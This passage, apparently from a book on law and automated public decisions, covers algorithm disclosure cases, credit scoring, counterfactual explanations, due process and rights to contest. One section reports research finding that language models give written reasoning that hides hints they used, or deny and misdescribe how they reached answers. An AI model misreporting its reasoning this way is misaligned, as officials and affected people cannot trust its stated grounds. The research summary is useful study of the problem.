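Galicia's regional government and transparency commission, however, have refused to release the AI model that the government uses to match unemployed people with job offers. They argue that publication would make them lose their return on investment and create unspecified security problems, according to Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026). Civio has appealed to the region's high court. The investment argument resembles the one that failed in BOSCO, but the Galician system is an AI model, and an outsider may learn much less from its inner workings than from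 BOSCO's rules.

Courts elsewhere in Europe have ruled both for and against disclosing the code that public bodies use. The Swedish town of Trelleborg automated its welfare decisions and refused to show a journalist the code, calling it a trade secret. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber 2024) reports that an administrative court of appeal ruled that the code was a public document. A Dutch court let parliament withhold the code of an app for watching its debates, according to FSFE.

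### An explanation that the person can follow

Freedom of information laws generally don't cover private companies, but the GDPR does. It gives the right to information about the "logic involved" to the person whose data the company used, not to any journalist or campaign group that asks.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reference agency, rated the customer a poor risk. An Austrian court found that the agency had not explained the assessment properly, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already provided enough information. The customer went back to court, and the judge there asked the Court of Justice how much information the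 agency had to provide.

The Court answered that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complicated formula is not enough, nor is a detailed account of every step of the calculation, because an ordinary person could not understand them. The Court tied this to another right in the GDPR, the right to contest certain automated decisions, since someone who does not know how a company used her data cannot argue that it used them wrongly.

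The Spanish judges in BOSCO insisted on the code and rejected a mere description, but they were dealing with a different need. Civio wanted to check a whole program against the law, and a simple summary would have left it relying on the ministry's word. A customer refused a phone contract needs to understand one result, which a page of code would not help her do. The Tribunal Supremo itself pointed out that the GDPR's right to an explanation is not the same as a right to source code.

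Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret, information that has commercial value because competitors do not have it. Austrian law generally denied access where it would endanger such a secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that thinks an explanation would give away a secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court did not decide what this customer should receive or whether the rating was right.

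### SCHUFA wins and loses

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, applied these principles to a much bigger agency, SCHUFA, in October 2026. The private company holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Banks, phone companies and online shops buy its scores to judge whether customers are likely to pay. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2023 that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

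SCHUFA gave people who asked about their scores a good deal of general information, including that it used logistic regression, a statistical method that weights each feature and converts the total into a probability. But it did not tell them which items had counted or how much, as Blasek (2025) pointed out in a conference talk. A few weeks before the October judgments, the legal scholar Ruth Janal complained that most German civil courts were continuing "business as usual" despite the EU rulings. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, contrasted the German courts with France, where private agencies may not collect such data on consumers.

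Four people sued the German credit agency SCHUFA after it sent each of them a letter in 2023 listing their stored data and the scores it had sent to businesses in the previous year. In the letters, SCHUFA also rated the risk from each type of data, such as past defaults, recent applications for credit and the length of the person's credit history, but it did not explain how these ratings combined into a score. In October 2025 an appeal court in Dresden ruled partly for the claimants, and SCHUFA appealed.

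On 21 October 2026 the Bundesgerichtshof set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that had gone against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back. But *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the written judgments, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other if a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone. It cannot refuse simply by calling the method a business secret. The judges also criticised six other appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. Some press coverage nevertheless treated the outcome as a plain victory for the company, and *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the court had ruled in favour of the "data collectors".

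The Dresden court must still examine each score separately to see whether it was decisive, and the claimants must rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague. Their claims over the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves, may fail. Lenders cannot have relied on a score they never saw, and the judges doubted that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers it. A consumer may therefore be entitled to an explanation of a score that a phone company bought, but not of the base score that SCHUFA sends her.

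SCHUFA replaced its scoring method on 17 March 2026, before the judgments but long after the letters in dispute. The new score adds up points for twelve criteria, which the company publishes. SCHUFA would now find it hard to argue that explaining how it weighs data must ruin its business. The old scores still matter to people who lost a loan or a contract because of them.

### Counterfactual explanations

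In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court of Justice said that telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result might satisfy the GDPR, even without a formula. Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation*. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it as a response to the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017).

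With the duplicate payment removed and the limit corrected, Mrs Hale's income in the four weeks before her claim was £1,272, and she needed less than £920 to qualify. The agency could give her at least two true counterfactuals. One is "We would have paid you if your income in those four weeks had been at least £353 lower." Another is "We would have paid you if you had applied eight days later", because the £400 she received three weeks before her claim would by then have fallen outside the 28 days. An agency that may choose will probably give the first, which sounds like an ordinary refusal, because the second makes the four-week rule look absurd.

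A counterfactual can also expose a mistake in the code. If the agency works it out by running the program, and the limit in the program is still £203, the counterfactual will give £203 rather than £230. Mrs Hale could then spot the mistake without seeing the code. If the agency works it out from the Act instead, the counterfactual won't reveal the mistake.

The method is more useful for scores, where there is no rule to quote. Suppose Mrs Hale's risk score of 74 consists of 38 points for her general circumstances, 12 for recently moving house, 9 for applying on paper and 15 for the irregular payment. Without the paper form she would have scored 65, without the move 62, and without the irregular payment 59. Any one of these changes would have brought her below the cut-off of 70 and released her money.

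In a complex model the features affect one another, so nobody can simply subtract points. A program instead tries many altered versions of Mrs Hale's claim, *x*, and keeps the closest version, *x′*, that gets a different result, which here means a score *f*(*x′*) of 70 or less. Someone has to define "closest", for example by deciding how many pounds of income are equivalent to one house move. There is no mathematically correct answer, and a different definition can give a different explanation.

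Companies like counterfactuals because they reveal little about the model, which also makes them attractive to a judge who has to protect a trade secret. They give people something to act on if they can change the feature, such as an unpaid bill. But they are a poor way of finding out whether a decision was lawful. If the agency tells Mrs Hale only that applying online would have given her a lower score, she will not learn that it also penalised her for moving house, or whether paper applicants are in fact more likely to make false claims. The October 2026 judgments go further, because someone who knows how SCHUFA weighed every type of data can dispute a weight.

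### When officials cannot explain their own system

In the cases discussed so far, the ministry or company could have explained its system but preferred not to. Courts in Italy and France have considered what happens if it cannot explain the system.

Under a 2015 school reform, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers were sent to distant provinces they had not asked for, while lower-ranked colleagues got posts near home, and nobody could explain why. On 8 April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of these teachers. The court thought automation suitable for large, repetitive tasks. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, so the people it affects must be able to learn who wrote it, how it reaches its results, and what priorities and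 data it uses. Judges must also be able to review it fully. The court conceded that understanding such a system takes technical and statistical skills as well as legal ones, which is what it meant by the "multidisciplinary" character that Biber discusses. The ministry still had to translate its formula into a legal rule that people could read. The court found the whole procedure defective because no one could work out how the algorithm had allocated the posts.

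In another ruling about teachers that December, the Council set out three principles, drawing partly on the GDPR. People must be able to know that an automated decision exists and understand the logic behind it. A person must be able to check the result and reject it. The system must not discriminate. The Council also rejected the idea that a supplier's trade secrets could prevent disclosure, reasoning that a company that provides tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that goes with it. That is a stronger answer than the Spanish one, which depended partly on the state having written BOSCO itself. By contrast, Wisconsin's Supreme Court in *Loomis* (2016) let a sentencing judge consult a risk score whose formula the vendor kept secret.

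The teachers' algorithm was a set of fixed rules that the ministry should have been able to explain. France's Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, dealt with harder cases on 12 June 2018, when it upheld a law allowing more administrative decisions to rest solely on an algorithm. It upheld the law because of its safeguards. An official notice must disclose that an algorithm made the decision, the person affected can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics, and a human must reconsider the case if that person appeals. If officials cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, such as a trade secret, they may not use it as the sole basis for a decision.

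The Council added its own requirement that officials control the system well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in plain terms, how it treated her case. Officials therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and validation.

The ruling does not ban machine learning. A model can be trained on past claims and then fixed, so that it does not revise its own rules while in use, and officials can approve each new version before they adopt it. The requirement to explain decisions in detail is harder to meet with such a model, and approval alone does not meet it. The ruling also covers only decisions based solely on the algorithm, so the limit does not apply if an official looks at the output before signing, even if she understands the model no better than the claimant does.

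### Whether a decision without reasons can be lawful

Some lawyers would go further than the French rule. They argue that an official must have lawful grounds for a decision, and that the output of a system nobody understands is not by itself a ground. On this view, an official who simply follows the output has no reasons, even if she signs the decision, and the decision is unlawful. The Hague judges in the SyRI case quoted an official advisory body that took a similar view. As Biber recounts, it warned that an algorithm might predict the outcome of a court case quite accurately without considering the merits. A public body that relies on such a system, even partly, cannot properly justify what it does.

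The usual objection is that people are not transparent either. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. The volunteers noticed the switch at most about a quarter of the time. When they missed it, they readily explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. An official who writes that a claimant "lacked credibility" may likewise be justifying a reaction she cannot explain.

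This is good evidence against trusting introspection, but the law depends little on introspection. A judge who reviews Mrs Hale's refusal asks whether the Act allows the ground in the letter and whether the evidence supports it, not what happened in the caseworker's brain. A good legal ground is still good if someone arrived at it by intuition.

Sometimes it matters whether the stated reason was the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the government's only stated reason, enforcing voting rights law, appeared contrived. The judges could reach that conclusion because they had emails, drafts and a record of what officials had done beforehand. They did not require officials to have only one motive, and the government could still try again with an honest explanation.

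Language models complicate this because they will write reasons for any result, usually in good prose. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), tested whether these reasons match the computation that produced the answer. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning made it look as if the model had worked out the answer from the question.

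Asking the model directly does not solve the problem. William Walden (2026), in *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, built on this work and found that models would deny having used a hint even when experiments showed that they had. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

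The mismatch is sometimes smaller. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory answers, each with a plausible argument, in 13% of pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so in 0.04%. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that when a task is so hard that a model has to work through it in writing, the text is a much better guide to what the model is doing. All these experiments used models that are now old and tested them mostly on puzzles rather than benefit claims. Newer models may do better or worse, so an agency would have to test its own.

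An official should therefore treat a model's written reasons as a draft, not as evidence of why the model gave its answer. A draft can still be useful. If it mistakes Mrs Hale's arrears for monthly income, the caseworker can check her letter and reject the recommendation. If the caseworker checks the facts and the law and finds the draft right on both, she can adopt it as her own reasons. The argument against unexplained decisions still applies if the agency withholds Mrs Hale's grant and can give no reason except her score of 74, because the Act does not make a high score a ground for withholding it. The argument does not rule out using the score to choose which files to open first, provided that whoever opens them decides on the evidence.

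Checking the draft letter will not catch every unfair refusal. Suppose the model recommends refusal more often for people with foreign names, always citing a real gap in their paperwork, but does not recommend refusal for others with the same gap. Every refusal letter would give a true and lawful ground, so a caseworker could find the unfairness only by comparing the refusals with the claims the agency paid.

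## Notice, a hearing and the power to contest

A refusal letter gives only the agency's side, even when its stated ground is true and lawful. *Due process* is the notice, hearing and impartial decision that the state owes people before or after it takes something from them. The term is American, and lawyers in Commonwealth countries call the same thing procedural fairness or natural justice. *Contestability* is a person's real ability to challenge a decision and have it changed.

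Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, compared countries including the United States, Spain, Estonia and China, and found none that exempts automated decisions from the usual appeals and court challenges. But she warns that people may have no way to prove a mistake if they don't know how the system works.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five points at which a challenge can fail. Mrs Hale may get no reason for her refusal. She may get a reason that she cannot check, such as an income figure without the payments used to calculate it. She may have a bank statement that proves the agency counted her £400 twice, but nobody to show it to. She may reach an appeals officer who has no published standard for reversing a refusal. Or the officer may agree with her but the agency may never correct its records, so the program refuses her again next winter.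 An agency with either of the last two faults could still truthfully say that it offers an appeal.

### A hearing before the money stops

In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who thought a family no longer qualified for welfare had to discuss it with them and then persuade a supervisor. The family received a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official, in writing, for a review. If that official agreed with the caseworker, the payments stopped at once. The family could have a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if they won. State rules allowed 22 working days for the hearing and the decision, but officials admitted they didn't keep to that limit.

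In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Recipients may have nothing else to live on while they wait for a later hearing, and people struggling to find food and rent are badly placed to fight a bureaucracy. The state must give them timely notice with detailed reasons. They must be able to speak to the person who decides, present evidence, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer, although the state need not pay for one. The decision-maker must have had no part in the original decision, must rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and must give reasons.

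The justices thought letters were a poor substitute for speaking, because many recipients could not write well and a speaker can respond to whatever seems to worry the official. A risk score makes the right to question witnesses much harder to use, because a person cannot question a program about how it reached its result.

Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that the government would have to keep paying people it believed ineligible, most of whom could never repay the money. He also predicted that agencies would investigate applicants for longer before paying them anything. The ruling protected people already receiving welfare, not new applicants.

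### What a check is worth

George Eldridge wanted the same protection for his disability benefits. After he filled in a questionnaire about his health, officials told him they intended to stop the payments and explained why. He replied by letter, but they stopped them anyway. An appeal would have taken more than a year, so he went to court and argued that he should have had a hearing first.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge and set out a test that American judges still use. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure (and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it), and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the majority thought Eldridge less likely than a welfare recipient to be destitute. It also reasoned that most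 cases depended on doctors' written reports, which a hearing would do little to improve, and that hearings for everyone would be expensive. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called the majority's view of Eldridge's need speculative and noted that his family had lost their home and furniture and were all sleeping in one bed.

Eldridge lost only his claim to an oral hearing before his benefits stopped. He already had the right to the agency's reasons, a summary of the evidence, access to his file through a representative and a chance to reply. He could also get a full hearing later, with back payments if he won. An agency whose software stops a benefit without warning gives the recipient much less protection.

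The test can be worked through with invented figures. An agency ends 10,000 people's benefits a year, and each person whose benefits it ends wrongly loses $3,600. For $90 a case, a caseworker could telephone the person and check the file first, which would catch 60% of the mistakes. Checking everyone costs 10,000 × $90, or $900,000. If *e* is the share of terminations that are wrong, the check prevents losses of 10,000 × *e* × 0.6 × $3,600. It therefore pays for itself when

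*e* > 90 ÷ (0.6 × 3,600) ≈ 4.2%.

With an error rate of 10%, the check saves 600 people a total of $2.16 million. With an error rate of 2%, it saves 120 people $432,000, less than half its cost. If the caseworkers only glance at the screen and catch 20% of the mistakes, the break-even error rate rises to 12.5%.

Claimants bear the losses in this calculation. The check would never save the agency money, because each wrongful termination saves it $3,600. An agency that automates to cut spending therefore has little financial reason to look for these mistakes, which is a good argument for having a court weigh the cost of the check against claimants' losses.

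Real cases are rarely this simple, because nobody knows the error rate. In *Mathews* the two sides' figures for the same system ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%. With the invented costs, the check would fail at the lower figure and easily pass at the higher one. Without doing any such calculation, the justices said cost alone does not settle the matter and gave substantial weight to officials' good-faith judgment about what procedure was fair.

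### Whether fairness belongs in the sum

Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, objected in 1976 that the *Mathews* test treats preventing mistakes as the only benefit of a hearing. People also want a hearing because it means being treated as someone whose account matters. If accuracy is all that counts, the case for a hearing weakens as the software improves, and nobody would be entitled to one if the software made no mistakes.

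One reply is that hearings use money that could otherwise go to other claimants, as the justices pointed out. An official who refuses to weigh dignity against money still has to decide how long each hearing lasts and how many staff to hire. *Mathews* also repeats the rule that the state must give some form of hearing before it finally takes a person's property, so the weighing mostly determines when the hearing happens and how elaborate it is. Guaranteeing that minimum and weighing costs beyond it seems the best way to reconcile the two positions, though it gives Mashaw less than he wanted. A person accused of fraud would be entitled to notice and a chance to answer however accurate the program was, and cost would affect only what further procedure she gets.

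Experiments support Mashaw's view that people value being heard. In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students work towards a target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke too late to change anything still thought the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people an invented loan decision. The chance to contest it made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. In a study by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues (2022), people preferred a quick review by a human in which they could take part.

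These results also suggest that an agency hearing appeals could make people feel fairly treated by listening politely, even if it never changed a decision. Satisfaction surveys are therefore poor evidence that people can contest its decisions.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS to look for fraud. Until August 2015, the agency let the program decide many cases alone. Government Technology reported that the agency could demand that people repay their benefits plus penalties of four times the amount, and that it took money from their wages and tax refunds.

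People could appeal, as Grant Bauserman did. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told him in December 2014 that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website. His protest went to the state's hearing service, which sent it back to the agency. In June 2015, before the protest was decided, the agency took his tax refund. He filed a class action on 9 September, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void". It eventually returned his money.

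Teddy Broe missed the deadline to protest because the agency had sent its messages to his online benefits account, which he no longer checked after his benefits ended. The agency took his tax refunds and rejected his appeal as late, but later reversed that decision and paid him back. A state audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to better explain to people why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

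The often-quoted error rate of 92% covers only people who appealed. It comes from an earlier audit, in February 2016, which found that 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the program had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

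Most of these people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The program also made wrong fraud findings because it averaged quarterly wages. In one batch of 6,872 reversals, 72% involved this averaging, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly averaged annual income.

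Getting the money back did not compensate people for the months without it. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled, four to three, that people can claim damages from the state for breaches of its constitution, including violations of the right to due process. They cannot do so if the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government, or if another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third, Justice Elizabeth Clement, would have kept an earlier test that lets courts allow damages in some cases, but thought that Bauserman's case did not meet it. Because the case had not reached trial, the majority had to assume that Bauserman's allegations were true, and the judges made no finding about how MiDAS worked.

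The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people shared the money, Bridge Michigan (2024) reported, although the agency's review had covered 49,910. A six-month time limit was one obstacle, and it had already excluded Karl Williams, one of the plaintiffs.

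A second class action concerned demands for repayment that the agency made before it had dealt with people's protests or appeals. An appeal gives little protection if the agency can collect the money before considering the appeal. The case led to a $55 million fund, which a court provisionally approved in April 2024, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024).

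### Idaho's budgets and Houston's scores

People in Michigan struggled to get a timely answer, while those in Idaho and Houston had complaint procedures but could not find out enough to use them.

Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for the care of people on low incomes, gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for support. The state calculated these budgets with a formula, and in 2011 many fell sharply. When people asked why, officials called the formula a trade secret. The resulting class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, covered about 4,000 people. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the state from cutting budgets without proper notice.

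The claimants' lawyers eventually obtained the formula, which was in a spreadsheet. One of them, Richard Eppink, said the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records before building the formula because the data were so poor. In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill held that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process. He also required the state to make sure that people who could not manage an appeal had someone suitable to help them. Idaho could still use a formula if it was sound and regularly tested. In a 2017 settlement, the state agreed to develop a new system.

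Houston's school district rated its teachers with software from SAS. The software compared pupils' test results with the results it had predicted for them, and attributed the difference to the teacher. At one point the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Teachers could challenge a rating, but they could not check the calculation because SAS kept its method secret. The district also told them that correcting one teacher's score would mean paying to run the whole analysis again, which might change everyone else's score.

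In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. He accepted that SAS could keep its method secret, but reasoned that if a public body cannot use a secret method fairly to dismiss people, it must give up the policy. He rejected the separate claim that using the scores was irrational. The case never reached trial. In October the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

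### How few people appeal, and how often they win

In Michigan, appeals had resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases when the agency began reviewing the 62,784 that nobody had appealed, which suggests an appeal rate of about 7%. Appeals are also uncommon in American health insurance. In 2023 the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans for older people refused about 3.2 million requests to approve care, according to the research organisation KFF. Patients appealed 11.7% of the refusals and at least partly won 81.7% of those appeals. Both people and software had made the original decisions.

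Most appeals can succeed even when most refusals are correct. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Of the 100 people it wrongly refused, 20 appeal and the other 80 get nothing. Of the 900 it rightly refused, 10 appeal. If the tribunal decides every case correctly, 20 of the 30 appeals succeed, a success rate of 67%, although the agency's error rate among refusals is 10%.

This is a selection effect. People who appeal differ from people who do not, often because they have stronger cases. Selection partly explains the dispute over figures in *Mathews*. The 58.6% reversal rate covered only people who had already lost a first review and appealed again, whereas the overall rate was 12.2%. Most of those reversals came at the first review, which typically took two months, and leaving them out produced the 3.3%. The justices added that claimants could submit new evidence at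 any stage, so a reversal might mean that officials had seen better medical evidence, not that they had misread the original file.

Selection can also hide mistakes, because some people with good grounds for appeal never file one. In *Goldberg* the justices quoted a warning that an appeal takes a degree of security and tenacity "which few dependent people have". Others may not know that they can appeal, or may never have seen the decision. Unusually, the Michigan agency also reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. Its percentages imply that it reversed about 44,000 of the 62,784, or 70%. That is lower than the 92% among people who appealed, as selection would predict, but it shows that the lack of an appeal was not evidence that a finding was right. An agency that wants to know its error rate should check a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody has complained about.

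### Designing a right to contest

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron argued that software combines making general rules with deciding individual cases, which the law keeps separate. When an agency makes a rule for everyone, US law usually requires public notice and a chance to comment. When it decides one person's case, that person may be entitled to a hearing. A programmer who turns a statute into code can do both at once, without notice, comment or a hearing. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

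Citron proposed that systems record the facts and rules behind each decision, so that the agency can give proper notice and a hearing officer can see what happened. She said agencies should warn hearing officers about automation bias, and the officers should explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. She also said agencies should publish their code, test it and let the public comment on it before they use it. She advised against automating decisions that call for judgment about individual circumstances.

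She also thought that judges applying *Mathews* should count the benefit to everyone whose case depends on the same program. An expert's examination of the code might cost $50,000, far too much to spend on one person's $3,600. Spread over the 10,000 terminations in the invented example, it costs $5 a case, and if it uncovers a mistake that affects 500 people, it prevents $1.8 million in losses. This improves on the usual calculation, which treats each error as separate. Her record of rules is harder to apply to a model trained on past claims, because such a model may contain no rule that a hearing officer could compare with the statute.

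A law can also simply give people a right to contest, as Article 22 of the GDPR does for certain decisions that companies and public bodies make solely by automated means. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban compared such rights in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They sorted them by whether the law spells out the procedure, and whether it also says what entitles a person to win. The combinations give four types, here with invented wording for Mrs Hale's grant:

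| | No stated grounds for winning | Stated grounds for winning |
|---|---|---|
| **Open procedure** | "You may contest a refusal." | "You may contest a refusal. We must reverse it if your average weekly income over the year was below £230." |
| **Detailed procedure** | "You may contest a refusal within 30 days. A different officer must reply within 14 days." | "You may contest a refusal within 30 days. A different officer must reply within 14 days, and must reverse it if your average weekly income over the year was below £230." |

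The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision leaves companies and agencies to design the process, and it does not say when a challenge should succeed. The US Fair Credit Billing Act is more specific. It lists the kinds of billing error that a credit card customer can dispute, gives her 60 days to do so in writing, and requires the lender to acknowledge her letter within 30 days.

Mrs Hale would do best with the bottom-right version, which sets both the averaging period and the deadline. Detailed rules suit a grant with a simple income test, but they are harder to write for a decision such as whether someone is a suitable foster parent, because the grounds are difficult to list in advance. Deadlines also don't help someone who never sees the notice. Michigan's statute gave people 30 days to ask for a hearing, but Broe missed that deadline.

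### Challenging the system before it is used

Individual appeals are good at finding mistakes specific to one person. Only Mrs Hale knows that she received £400 once, not twice. But the officer can correct her record without changing the four-week average, and the program will go on applying it to other pensioners.

A class action can deal with a shared mistake, as the Idaho case did for thousands of people who could not easily have sued alone, but it comes after the harm. Pensioners' groups could catch a mistake like the four-week average before launch if the agency published its rules and asked for comments, but they could not catch the duplicate payment, which did not yet exist. An agency therefore needs to allow challenges both before launch and afterwards.

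AI systems are difficult to challenge in court before they are used. US federal courts generally require the person suing to show an actual or imminent injury, and an unused system may not have injured anyone. Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022) supports campaign groups that contest the rules and standards behind AI systems as well as individual decisions. It concedes that this takes money and expertise that few groups have, and that such groups appoint themselves to speak for the public. They may also prefer a case that could set a useful precedent to one that would help the most people.

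Ferrari Zumbini explains that in Austria a person can intervene in an automated procedure before it ends, have it suspended and ask for a human assessment. This protects people who know that the procedure is under way and can see that it is going wrong.

### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes letting people gather evidence without going to court. After an unfavourable decision, they would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the version of the system that decided their case. They could change details of their claim up to 50 times and see whether the result changed. The agency or company would not have to reveal the code. If a change that should not matter turned a refusal into an approval, or moved a score substantially, the person would have grounds for an appeal and the organisation would have to justify the difference.

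A counterfactual explanation is similar, but the organisation chooses which change to report, whereas here Mrs Hale would choose. If the program refused her on a yearly average of £226 although the limit was £230, she could lower the income figure until the program paid her. That would happen at £202, so she could discover the mistyped limit of £203 without reading any code.

Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. In the disputes that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), compared with one of 11 (9%) for people without access. The quality of the explanation people had received made almost no difference to whether they succeeded.

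Stewart accepts that these figures do not show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and a strong case may be more likely to persuade a judge to order disclosure. The coding is another problem, because one person did all of it and, in borderline cases, counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. Claimants who can do that probably have better cases anyway. The paper also wrongly lists *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) among cases in which platforms escaped liability through a statutory immunity after full scrutiny of their algorithms. The US Supreme Court found that the complaint did not state a valid claim under an anti-terrorism law, so the case never reached the evidence stage.

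The case for the proposal does not depend on these percentages, because the Houston teachers and the Idaho claimants needed a way to check the results. It would work best for people who, like Mrs Hale, already know what the correct answer should be. It is harder to apply to fraud scores, because a dishonest claimant could use the same 50 attempts to learn how to stay below the cut-off of 70. Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives test fraud detection systems. An organisation might also make the test copy behave better than the real system, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced inspections to address this, which would require a regulator with enough staff and technical skill.

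## When a person must make the decision

A test copy of the program might help Mrs Hale find the mistake in her case, but it would not give her anyone to talk to. Many people feel that a person should make any decision serious enough to leave a pensioner short of money for heating. Lawyers have turned that feeling into several rules.

Under a *right to a human decision*, an official decides Mrs Hale's claim and software can at most advise. Under a *right to human review*, a program may refuse her claim, but she can then ask a person to reconsider. A *duty to supervise* requires an organisation to have someone monitor the system and step in when it goes wrong, but gives Mrs Hale no say in her case. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act imposes a duty to supervise. Once it applies, companies will have to design high-risk systems so that people can override them, stop them and understand their limits.

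Suppose the program would wrongly refuse 6,000 pensioners because it uses the four-week average. If officials must decide every claim, they consider all 6,000 claims before the pensioners lose the money, though they may simply copy the program's mistake. If the pensioners have only a right to review, and 7% use it, as in Michigan's fraud cases, officials consider 420 claims. A supervisor could find all 6,000 mistakes at once by comparing the refusals with annual incomes, but only if she thinks to do so.

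Each rule achieves little without *meaningful human involvement*, which means the person involved has the authority, information and time to reach a different result from the machine.

### The argument for a human decision

The case for a right to a human decision combines several claims. The state owes each person individual attention, and someone must answer for what the state does to her. An official should be able to spare her when applying a rule would be cruel. People also notice mistakes that a machine would repeat. If only humans can do these things, or if they do them best, a human should decide.

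In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, an American law professor, examined the possible justifications for such a right and concluded that none supports a general one.

Like models, officials with hundreds of files sort people into types, often from a few facts and a first impression. A model can use many more details of someone's life, so its decision may be more individual. Huq also denies that people need a human decision-maker in order to take part and receive reasons. An agency could let Mrs Hale explain her £400 before the program runs. But this works only if the program can use what she writes. If it has no box for arrears, her explanation won't affect the decision, however many other facts the program uses.

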